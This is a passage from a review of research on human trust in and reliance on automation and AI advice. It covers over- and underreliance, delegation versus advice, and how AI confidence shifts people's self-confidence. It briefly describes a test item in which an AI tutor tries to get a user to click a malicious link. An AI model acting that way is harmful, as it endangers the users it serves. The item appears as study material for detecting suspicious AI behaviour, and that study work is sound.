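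People who trust automation more seem to look at it less. Patton averaged three correlations between trust and visual monitoring and obtained r = −.31, so trust accounts for about 10% of the differences in how much people look. That is a moderate relationship, but it is based on few people. Two of the correlations (−.25 and −.27) come from the same 35 people, and the third (−.41) comes from only six. Weighting them by sample size gives about −.27. Patton also excluded a study of 45 people because clicking for information takes more effort than a glance. In that study, people with more trust opened additional information more often (r = .35), and including it changes the unweighted average to −.14.

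### Following the display

In the last hours of the *Royal Majesty*'s voyage, the officers were "sailing the map display", in the NTSB's phrase, even though they also had direct evidence that the electronic map was wrong. The chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye, and he thought he did not need to because it matched the map. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Later the lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

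At this stage the map worked like advice. The officers could see what it showed as well as other evidence, and they followed the map. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong output, as when the officers accepted the wrong buoy because it fitted the map. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the officers sailed on because the position alarm was silent.

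One system can encourage both kinds of mistake. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that when fingerprint examiners receive a computer's ranked list of possible matches, they tend to declare false matches near the top and miss true ones further down. Most experiments on AI advice would not detect the second kind of mistake, because they show a recommendation in every case.

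People can also accept a wrong recommendation for different reasons. One is *anchoring*, in which they start from the displayed answer and don't move far enough away from it. They may never have decided that the system knows better. Others decide to defer because they judge that the system is more likely than they are to be right. The final answer is the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting accepted recommendations.

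Having people settle on their own answer before they see the recommendation can help reduce overreliance. This should make them harder to mislead if anchoring is the main problem, but people who defer because they think the system is better should do so whenever they see its answer.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In the student-records experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 152 people saw the AI's prediction immediately and 146 gave their own answer before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation listing the three details that best supported the prediction.

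Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, which would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 61%. Agreement with the AI across all cases also rose slightly, but that could have been chance (p = .06).

The order had no overall effect on reported trust, but it changed the effect of explanations:

| Average trust (1–5) | AI's answer at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
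| With explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Without explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |

People who thought they knew enough about university studies trusted the AI more if they answered before seeing its prediction, while people who did not think so trusted it more if they saw its prediction at once. Neither explanations nor knowledge had a reliable effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions.

Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. According to Spillner and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less often with an AI, and a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced overreliance. But the 2021 study compared people who answered first with people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation from the start, so its groups differed in two ways. The newer experiment varied order and explanations separately.

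The result is evidence against anchoring as the main cause of overreliance in this task. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Some may have found the records inconclusive and reasonably deferred to the AI. But the finding depends on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. The measure of overreliance also counts people who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer.

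### Guidance that is right half the time

Pearson and colleagues tested whether people follow guidance more when they think it comes from an AI. Their 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Every face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for others. Participants did not know that the guidance was wrong for half the faces.

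Whether the guidance was said to come from an AI or a human made no reliable difference. On average, people with supposed AI guidance agreed with it on 48.4 of the 80 faces and got 66% right, while those with supposed human guidance agreed on 46.9 and got 67% right. Both groups together agreed with right guidance on an average of 30.3 faces and with wrong guidance on 17.3. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful.

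The figures don't support that conclusion. In an earlier study, people who judged such faces without guidance got 67% right. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong. Participants agreed with it on about 3.5 more faces than this when it was right and about four more when it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have influenced them about equally in both cases, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

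In the AI group, people with less negative attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Sensitivity averaged 0.87, and was 0.19 lower for each point less negative on the five-point attitude scale. The researchers found no such relationship among people given human guidance, and suggest that AI may be uniquely able to bias decisions. But the effect could be the same size in both groups even if it was significant in only one, and only a direct comparison could show a difference. Positive attitudes, which the questionnaire measured separately, did not predict performance.

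People also reported their own reliance inaccurately. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on about 50 of the 80 faces.

### Experience with AI in a national security task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined whether experience with AI makes people more or less likely to follow it. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

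Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among people with somewhat more, and 16% among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. They argue that complete beginners avoid AI, people with slight experience rely on it too much, and people with a lot of experience are more balanced.

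The rates alone can't show that anyone relied too much, because they count changes to right and wrong answers together. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people, since three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the public had limited experience of AI in 2023 and today's users may fall elsewhere on the curve.

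The study also reports that self-confidence made people less likely to change their answers. Those who got all five practice rounds right switched after 18% of the AI's suggestions, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But the study measured self-confidence by the practice score. People with high scores were better at the task, so they had good reason to keep their answers whether or not they felt confident.

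### Good advice refused, good automation switched off

Underreliance is harder to see than overreliance. After an accident, investigators can identify the wrong output that someone followed, but nobody investigates a factory that runs slightly worse because its operators leave a controller off. In Lee and See's example, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Participants in Patton's ship experiment also often left a helpful aid off.

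Patton notes that people tend to underestimate how reliable automation is and use it too little. Sometimes they instead follow a system about as often as it is right, a pattern called *probability matching*. This looks well calibrated but wastes good advice. Take a yes-or-no task in which the system is right 80% of the time and the person has no way to tell when. Following it every time gives 80% accuracy. Following it on a random 80% of cases and doing the opposite on the rest gives

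0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Patton reports that when an alerting system gives many false alarms, people respond more slowly or not at all to its alerts, including the real ones.

Experts are especially likely to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which experienced radiologists dismissed correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and professional forecasters lost accuracy by giving algorithms less weight than laypeople did. In a field study of three radiology departments, staff in two of them stopped using the AI's output because it took too much work to deal with. Advice can thus go unused even when people don't think it is bad.

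### When an AI sometimes declines to answer

If weighing advice tires people, they might keep listening to an AI that gives less of it. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people, who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

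One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other had an AI that twice declined, with the message "No advice available." The researchers told the second group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they actually chose the two decisions without advice at random. In the last two decisions, both groups received advice, which always recommended a good option that the participant had not already chosen.

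| Advice accepted in the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts", the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, accepted more advice after the AI had sometimes declined. Everyone else accepted less, and although that drop could have been chance, the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. The accuracy of people's first answers did not explain the pattern, so their beliefs about their competence seem to have mattered more than their actual competence.

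By declining to answer, the AI seems to have prevented a fall in acceptance of its advice. When self-rated experts had initially chosen a poor option, they accepted the AI's advice 60.6% of the time before it first declined and 67.2% afterwards. With the AI that always advised, the rate fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the same period. These figures come from only 182 responses, and that fall was not quite statistically significant.

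Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Self-rated experts found the decisions less demanding when the AI sometimes declined (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while everyone else found them equally demanding with either AI. However, they estimate that reduced effort raised the experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15, so most of the effect is still unexplained.

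The comparison may also have favoured the AI that sometimes declined to advise. On the two decisions where it would have given no advice, the other AI recommended the alternative good option, even to people who had already made a good choice. Self-rated experts may have lost patience with these needless corrections, although those the AI disagreed with more often did not accept less advice later.

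Higher acceptance isn't always an improvement. Someone who had already chosen a good option gained nothing by switching to the other one, so refusing that advice was not underreliance. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance rose, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). An exploratory analysis found that declining to answer improved their final accuracy relative to everyone else's. But the AI never gave wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether people who stay receptive to good advice also become easier to mislead.

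### Whether low self-confidence is a fault

People with little self-confidence tend to rely more on automation. Whether this is harmful depends on how good the system is compared with the person, so low self-confidence is not always a weakness to correct.

If a person gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, their AI adviser gets 80% right, and their errors are independent, then in every 100 questions only the AI is right on 32 and only the person is right on 12. If the person has so little self-confidence that they always defer, they score 80 but give up 12 right answers. If they are more confident and accept the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements, they overrely half as often, giving up six right answers, but score only 70 because they also reject 16 corrections.

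With an AI that is right only 50% of the time, the same deference lowers the first person's score from 60 to 50. Their self-confidence is no lower than before, but it now leads them to defer when they shouldn't. The chess players who blamed themselves for a poor assistant's mistakes were at risk of this kind of overreliance.

High reliance on advice is not evidence of overreliance, because the advice may be worth accepting. In the 2026 experiments, participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues agreed with the AI in about 73% of cases, and those in the study by Pearson and colleagues agreed with their guidance in about 60%. The AI in the first study, which predicted students' results, was right 73% of the time, while people who answered first were right 67% of the time before seeing its prediction. Accepting every prediction would therefore have been reasonable, and would have matched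 the 73% accuracy that participants achieved. Participants in the second study had less reason to agree, because the guidance about faces was no better than chance. Accepting all of it would have reduced their accuracy from about 67% to 50%.

Deferring works better still when people can tell which suggestions to accept. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, respondents with low practice scores made better use of the aid if they knew more about AI. When they switched between a right and a wrong answer, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. These people had good reason to doubt their own answers, and knowledge of AI may have helped them decide when to accept the aid's.

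The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were also right to think that a working GPS could fix the ship's position better than they could by dead reckoning. More confidence in their own dead reckoning would not have helped, since the failed GPS was also using dead reckoning. They needed to compare the GPS position with Loran-C and act on what the lookouts could see.

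## Comparing the two arrangements

People who take advice see the system's answer in every case, including cases they would not have delegated. Advice can therefore help them correct mistakes they didn't suspect, but it can also mislead them on cases they would have got right on their own.

To show that the arrangement itself changes reliance, researchers would have to randomly assign people to either delegate to an AI or take its advice, using the same AI and the same cases for both groups. Gor and colleagues cite a 2025 taxonomy of 66 studies, which found that few of them include both arrangements. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different experiments, or different stages of one experiment.

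### Aids that are always on and aids that people switch on

Patton contrasts aids that are always present with automation that people can turn on or off. People depend more on an always-present aid when it is more reliable and when the task is harder. Whether they turn on optional automation often depends on neither factor. In a 2016 study by Chavaillaz and colleagues, people chose among several levels of automation, including none, and the automation's reliability did not affect their choice. Three later studies by members of the same group found that reliability affected complacency but not the level people chose. In the route-planning experiment by de Vries and colleagues, however, people used a more reliable aid more often.

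This could mean that people who are struggling rely on an aid that is already in front of them but don't think to switch one on. The difference is whether a person has to act to get the aid. It is not a difference between advice and delegation, because the optional aids in Patton's own experiments only gave advice when switched on.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Someone working with an always-present alarm responds to it many times, so researchers can detect small changes in how often that person follows it. Someone deciding whether to switch an aid on may make only a few choices, and participants in Patton's warehouse experiment made two. A small effect of difficulty could show up in the first kind of study and go undetected in the second.

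Reconsidering the choice also takes effort. Patton reports that people tend to stay with one level of automation, and that controlling the level can add to their workload. In a 1995 study by Harris and colleagues, people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers did. A newcomer may leave an aid off during a hard trial because they are too busy to think about it, not because they have decided it wouldn't help.

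Difficulty may also affect how much people use optional aids. The study by Harris and colleagues found no effect, but it had only ten participants. In Patton's second experiment, people used the aid more at the hardest of four levels than at the easiest, which suggests that a large enough difference in difficulty can affect use. The older studies may have missed the effect because their tasks differed too little in difficulty. Since the two literatures also used different tasks, aids and participants, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

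### Choosing between one's own answers and the aid's

Two well-known sets of experiments asked people to choose between their own answers and a machine's. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had students look for a soldier in photographs of terrain. After a long series of trials alongside an aid, the students chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine their reward on a sample of those trials. They tended to choose their own.

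The students had already done the work when they made the choice, so relying on the aid could not save them any effort. They were also choosing between two finished sets of answers, and people may be reluctant to give up answers they have already produced. The students preferred their own answers, but someone deciding whether to start a task might choose differently. The aid's answers also came too late to serve as advice, since students could not use them to revise their own one by one.

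Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between the algorithm's and another person's. People chose between two sources in both cases, so the experiment changed the alternative to the algorithm, not whether people were delegating or taking advice. The result fits the idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence, because self-confidence matters only when one of the options is their own answer.

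An all-or-nothing choice could still reduce reliance in another way, by preventing compromise. If people feel that an aid should have some influence, as Wiczorek and Meyer suggested, they can give its advice some weight without abandoning their own judgment. They can't do this when they must use either their own answer or the machine's.

### One quiz with both arrangements

In the quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues, the same teams delegated on one kind of question and took advice on another. Each round began with a "tossup", a question that starts with obscure clues and gets easier as a moderator reads it aloud. Any player, including the AI teammates, could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and shut all its players out of the question. Before each tossup, teams decided whether to mute an AI without knowing what it would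 answer, so leaving it unmuted was delegation.

The team that answered a tossup correctly received a three-part "bonus" question. After settling on an answer to each part, the team took advice from two AI teammates, which also gave confidence scores and explanations.

The two error rates that Gor and colleagues emphasise, 3.9% for missed help and 1.7% for being misled, both come from the bonus questions. They measure mistakes people make with advice and do not measure delegation. For tossups, the researchers estimated how many points muting gained and whether it came too early or too late. No common measure shows whether teams relied on AI more in one stage than the other.

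Teams usually muted late, but this is weak evidence of overreliance. Players knew the AI agents only by nicknames and at first had no information about how good they were. The researchers compared the teams' timing with an ideal player's, who knew in advance what every AI would do. A team that waits for evidence before muting an AI will often act later than this ideal player. The AI was also on by default, so teams had to act to stop delegating but not to start.

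An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it, and teams muted AIs up to 30% more on topics where AIs did badly. One AI interrupted a question early to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the right answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it immediately. Muting stopped an AI from interrupting, but the team still got its suggestions on bonus questions.

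#### Missed help and misleading advice

The comparison between 3.9% and 1.7% seems to show that teams were too reluctant to take advice. A breakdown by whether either AI agreed with the team's first answer gives a different picture:

| | Team was wrong and did not adopt a right AI answer | Team was right and switched to a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| One or both AIs agreed with the team | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
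| Neither AI agreed with the team | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |
| Neither agreed, and the team was confident | 8.3% of 157 | 8.9% of 56 |

The 1.7% is a share of all cases in which the team started with the right answer. In most of these, at least one AI gave the same answer, so little drew the team away from it. When neither AI agreed with them, teams were misled much more often than they missed help. Among confident teams in that position, the two rates were almost equal.

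About half of the missed opportunities came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer. In most of these cases, the team kept its first answer, which one AI had supported. These misses reflect a problem with conflicting advice more than a general reluctance to use AI.

The exact rates are uncertain because the two groups of cases add up to 1,664, while the paper reports 1,440 bonus decisions. Even if the rates are correct, they don't support the idea that people rely too much when they delegate and too little when they take advice. When people take advice, which of these errors is more common depends on how often the AIs agree with them.

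### Suggested answers and delegated subtasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two ways of combining people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions where the model was least confident. Some questions required looking up facts or reading a long story, some tested graduate-level science, and others required judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

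One group answered without help from the researchers' AI, though they could use the internet and other tools. A second group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For a third group of 59, the model divided each question into smaller tasks and proposed an answer to each, and people helped with the tasks where its confidence was low. The model then combined the results into a final answer. The researchers recruited people separately for each method and do not report assigning them at random.

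The main comparison covers 122 questions:

| Accuracy | Model was right alone (46 questions) | Model was wrong alone (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks shared with people | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. Accuracy also rose by 5.3 points when the model was wrong, but this could have been chance (p = .21). Sharing subtasks made no reliable difference in either case. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers led to overreliance, and that sharing subtasks carried less risk of it.

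#### Whether people relied too much on the suggestions

The difference between 17.4 and 5.3 points is not enough to show overreliance, because people who follow advice even occasionally will gain most where it is right. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose slightly from 19.3%, so the advice did no harm on balance there. This was possible because the second suggestion was sometimes correct even when the model's final answer was not.

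The rate at which people adopted suggestions is more direct evidence. When the model was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. In these cases, they were right 22.0% of the time when they adopted a suggestion and 28.9% of the time when they rejected the suggestions. But people may have adopted suggestions more often on questions they found hard, where they would have done worse anyway.

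It is also unclear how much the suggestions' effect depended on whether the model was right. The gains differ by about 12 points, but a rough calculation from the reported margins of error gives a range of −2 to 26 for the true difference. Xu and colleagues tested each gain separately and reported no test of the difference.

#### What the subtask method delegated

The subtask method reverses delegation as most of the other experiments define it, because the model handed work to people and produced the final answer itself. On average, it divided a question into about nine subtasks and passed two of them to people. In their analysis, Xu and colleagues say these people didn't see the model's answers, but the interface showed them its proposed answer to every subtask. Hiding the model's answers therefore can't explain why the results differed from those with two suggestions.

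A better explanation is that the subtask method failed on some kinds of question. Of the 46 questions that the model got right alone, 14 were about suspicious behaviour, and the subtask method got all of those wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model's ten subtasks were about weeds, plants and cats, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On the other 32 questions, the subtask method was right about 52% of the time. Its low score on these 46 questions comes partly from this failure, and is not a sign that people were judging the model's answers more carefully.

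In other cases, people contributed little to the result. On questions about long stories, the method raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5% by majority vote, but the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people. The work was shared more evenly on questions that required several separate facts, where people received nearly half of the subtasks. Accuracy on these questions was 55%, compared with 45% for people without assistance and 30% for the model alone. There were only 20 such questions, so these percentages are imprecise.

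The results show that the success of delegating part of a task depends on dividing the task well. A person who receives advice on a whole question can notice that the AI has misunderstood it, but someone asked only about weeds and plants may not learn what the question was.

### Two experiments with the same kind of image task

Experiments involving some of the same researchers allow a closer comparison. In the image-classification experiment of August 2018, people who could delegate to an AI scored only 2.3 points more than people working alone. A year later, another experiment had an equally accurate AI give people advice instead, using the same numbers of images and labels.

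*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) reanalysed the later experiment. According to its online appendix, *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, the experiment randomly assigned 458 online workers to three groups. One worked alone, one saw the AI's recommended label, and one also saw how certain the AI was. In simulations based on the first two groups, one person with advice on every image scored 11.7 points more than one person without it, and the AI alone scored 8.9 points more.

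People gained about five times as much from advice as from delegation, and only those with advice did better than the AI alone. Many delegators may have gained little because they kept most of the images. In a follow-up to the 2018 experiment, people who could delegate freely handed over only 13%. Someone who is wrong on 28% of images and hands over 13% can pass on fewer than half of their errors, even if they hand over only images they would have got wrong. With advice, people see the AI's label for every image and may recognise the right one even when they did not realise their own answer was wrong.

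This is the best reason in these studies to think that the arrangement itself matters, but it comes from comparing separate experiments, run a year apart with different people. The unaided group in the later experiment was somewhat less accurate, at about 68%, which left more room to improve, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference. An experiment that randomly assigned people to delegate or take advice on the same images could settle the question.

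Telling people how certain the AI was did not increase the benefit of advice. It made them give less weight to wrong recommendations, but also slightly less to right ones, and their accuracy was almost the same as without this information.

### When automating a case beats advising on it

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta also ask whether, for each case, an organisation should let an AI decide alone, give a person the AI's advice, or leave the person to work without it. They call the first option automation. It differs from delegation as most experiments study it, because the organisation makes the choice instead of the person doing the work.

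Their model needs four quantities:

- a is the AI's chance of being right on the case
- h is the person's chance of being right alone
- r is the share of the person's wrong answers that they correct when the advice is right
- w is the share of their right answers that they give up when the advice is wrong

The third quantity is the same as relative AI reliance, and 1 − w is relative self-reliance. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's on cases of the same difficulty, their accuracy with advice is

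a × [h + r × (1 − h)] + (1 − a) × h × (1 − w)

The first part covers cases in which the advice is right, where the person ends up right if they already had the answer or accept the correction. The second part covers cases in which the advice is wrong, where the person ends up right only if they already had the answer and kept it.

Comparing this with the AI's own accuracy, a, gives a rule for automation. The rule uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the online appendix, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta prove that

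- automation beats advice if odds(AI) / odds(person) > (1 − w) / (1 − r)
- advice beats the person alone if odds(AI) / odds(person) > w / r

Take the person in the earlier example of 100 photographs, who corrected 60% of their errors after right advice and gave up 30% of their right answers after wrong advice. For this person, the first threshold is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 and the second is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. An organisation should automate a case if the AI's odds are more than 1.75 times the person's, withhold the advice if they are less than half, and provide it in between. Three made-up cases show the effect:

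| | AI's odds relative to the person's | AI alone | Person with advice | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the AI | 4.75 | **95%** | 90% | 80% |
| Equally hard for both | 1.00 | 70% | **76%** | 70% |
| Hard for the AI | 0.29 | 30% | 55% | **60%** |

In the first case, the person occasionally rejects advice from an AI that is almost always right. In the last, they accept too many of the AI's mistakes. Advice works best in the middle case, where neither the person nor the AI is clearly better and the person has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

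#### Two kinds of complementarity

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta call this ability *within-task complementarity*. It exists when people accept right advice more often than wrong advice (r > w). If they accept both equally often, both thresholds are 1, and accuracy with advice falls between the person's and the AI's. An organisation would then do better to use whichever of the two is more accurate on that case.

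*Between-task complementarity* exists when people and the AI are good at different cases. It favours dividing the cases between them, and the model predicts that automation then becomes more useful. Within-task complementarity favours advice.

The researchers applied their approach to the image data, using the AI's certainty to decide how to handle each image. The table shows the gains in percentage points over having one person classify each image without AI:

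| | AI decides every image | AI advises on every image | Best use chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| AI weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
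| AI stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

As the model predicts, advice helped more when people could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Choosing how to use the AI for each image helped far more when people and the AI had different strengths. When the AI was stronger than people, letting it decide everything worked about as well as choosing image by image. When the AI was weaker, automation lowered accuracy, but advice still helped slightly.

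The fitted lines for one person working on each image imply that the AI should decide alone when its certainty is above about 92%, and that the person should work without advice when it is below about 47%. This assumes that the AI's certainty matches its accuracy. At a certainty of 70%, for example, the lines predict 66% accuracy for a person alone and 76% for a person with advice.

Automation also frees people to work on other cases. With enough people for one per image, the best allocation automated the 64 easiest images, had one person classify each of the next 16 with AI advice, and had people classify the hardest 20 without AI. Because the automated images needed nobody, several people could work on each hard one. Part of the 19.5-point gain therefore comes from moving people to the hard images, and an office that automated easy cases but cut its staff would lose that part.

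#### Applying the model to delegation

In these simulations, the AI's certainty determines who handles each image, so people don't need to know when they are likely to be wrong. Delegators usually have to judge that themselves. Let r be the share they hand over of the cases they would get wrong, and w the share they hand over of the cases they would get right. If neither share depends on whether the AI is right, the same formula, with this small change, gives their accuracy with delegation.

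Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 70% of cases. If the person delegates 60% of the cases they would get wrong and 30% of those they would get right, they score 76%, the same as the person with advice in the middle row of the earlier table. If they delegate only 20% and 10% of those cases, they score 72%. A person will do better with advice than by delegating if they are better at judging answers than at predicting their own mistakes, and worse if the opposite is true.

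## What working with AI does to self-confidence

Self-confidence affects how much people rely on AI, but working with AI may also change their self-confidence. If an AI makes people more confident but no better at the work, they will handle cases themselves that they should hand over and reject advice they should accept. If it makes them less confident, they will defer more, as may have happened to the chess players who blamed themselves for a poor assistant's mistakes. Many experiments on reliance can't show such changes. Wiczorek and Meyer, for example, measured people's confidence only before they used the aid.

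A single rating can also mix three beliefs:

- confidence in the joint answer, which includes whatever the AI contributed
- confidence in one's own contribution, such as the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's
- confidence in one's ability without the system

Suppose someone is right 64% of the time alone and 78% of the time with an AI's advice. If they say they are 78% sure of their answers, their confidence matches their accuracy with the AI but is 14 points too high for their accuracy alone. Good advice justifies more confidence in the answers they reach with the AI, but not in their own ability unless they learn something from it.

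### Taking on the AI's confidence

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured all three beliefs. Their 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and stated their confidence in each prediction on a scale from 51% to 100%. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. When working with the AI, they gave their own answer before seeing its prediction and confidence. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%. Without help, participants were right 64% of the time.

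For each person and each block, the researchers calculated how far the person's confidence was from the AI's:

gap = |person's average confidence − 80.4%|

Someone whose confidence averages 70% has a gap of 10.4 points, which shrinks to 5.4 if their confidence rises to 75%. For someone who starts at 90%, the gap shrinks if they become less confident.

On average, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's was smaller when they worked with the AI than when they had worked alone, and it remained smaller in the last block, after the AI was removed. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, and some who started out less confident became more confident. Their accuracy did not change reliably across the blocks, so greater skill can't explain the shift.

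Half of the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which weakened the effect:

| Reduction in the gap, in standard deviations | With the AI | Alone again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The last of these reductions could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the shift lasts after people stop using the AI if they can see their own results. People who see that they get a third of the cases wrong have good reason to be less than 80% confident.

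Li and colleagues suggest that people imitate the AI's confidence, as they do with human partners. But every participant saw the same AI, and no group did all 120 cases alone, so people's confidence might have drifted in the same direction with practice. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* shows why a comparison group matters. In its experiment on automated target recognition, people were less confident in the first condition without automation than in the second. Either the automation or practice may have made them more confident. A better test of imitation would randomly give some people an AI that states 65% confidence and others one that states 90%.

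#### Whether the shift does any harm

An AI's stated confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on how confident the person was at first. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made their calibration worse. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and goes from 70% to 75% confidence goes from 6 points overconfident to 11. Another 25 participants were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it improved their calibration.

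The researchers also report that more accurate people were slightly more confident in the first block (r = .17), but not in the later ones (r = .06 and .03). They take this as a sign that calibration got worse overall. But the relationship was weak from the start, and a rough calculation suggests that the drop could be due to chance.

Ninety participants made the final decision themselves and rated their confidence again after seeing the AI's answer. On average, their confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for their first answers and by only 3.0 points for their final answers. Since 88% of the final answers matched the AI's, the accuracy of those answers was probably not far from 80%. Confidence close to 80% was therefore reasonable for the final answers, though too high for most people's first answers.

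### Asking for advice and being given it

The two experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* used a more open-ended task. Participants wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Before and after each one, they rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in planning the event and in the AI's information about it. The advice was a plan GPT-4 had written in advance, from which the researchers had removed important steps. A language model later scored each participant's plan on how many steps of a reference answer it contained.

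In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive advice on the second and third events or to work alone throughout.

| | People chose | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Steps included without advice | 27% | 44% |
| Steps included with advice | 55% | 56% |
| Plans or steps that made up for an omission, without advice | 30% | 25% |
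| The same, with advice | 15% | 18% |
| Self-confidence afterwards | Rose more in people who declined advice | Same average with and without advice |
| Confidence in the AI afterwards | Rose more in people who asked for advice | Higher with advice |

Advice from an AI made people's plans more complete, but people who had the advice were less likely to include steps that the AI had left out. They seem to have used the AI's plan without checking it thoroughly.

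In the first experiment, where people could choose whether to take advice, those who declined it gained more self-confidence. They may have learned that they could manage alone, or wanted to justify their decision. They were also more confident to begin with, so the experiment can't show how advice affects self-confidence.

The second experiment found no average effect of advice on people's confidence in themselves. The abstract nevertheless reports that advice increased it. That conclusion comes from an interaction in which confidence before the task predicted confidence afterwards less strongly among people who received advice. People who started one standard deviation below the average ended about a tenth of a standard deviation higher with advice than without it, and those who started one standard deviation above ended about a tenth lower. Advice may therefore have brought people's ratings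 slightly closer together.

Even the interaction is uncertain (p = .042). The researchers planned for 200 participants and added 100 more, as their plan allowed, because the first results were inconclusive.

The rating is also ambiguous, because "How confident were you in planning this event?" could refer to the finished plan or to the person's own part in it. People who copied more of the AI's text reported more self-confidence afterwards, which makes sense if they were rating the finished plan. But the experiment assigned the advice, not how much of it people used, so those who copied more may also differ in other ways.

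The fourth event gives a clearer measure of self-confidence, because everyone planned it alone and rated their confidence beforehand. Earlier advice made no difference to that rating. Self-confidence fell slightly over the experiment in both groups.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the lasting shift in the income experiment. Participants in the income experiment saw an AI's confidence 40 times and then did more of the same task, whereas the event planners received advice twice and then planned a different kind of event. The event planners also received a written plan rather than a prediction with a confidence percentage.

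#### Whether confidence still tracked accuracy

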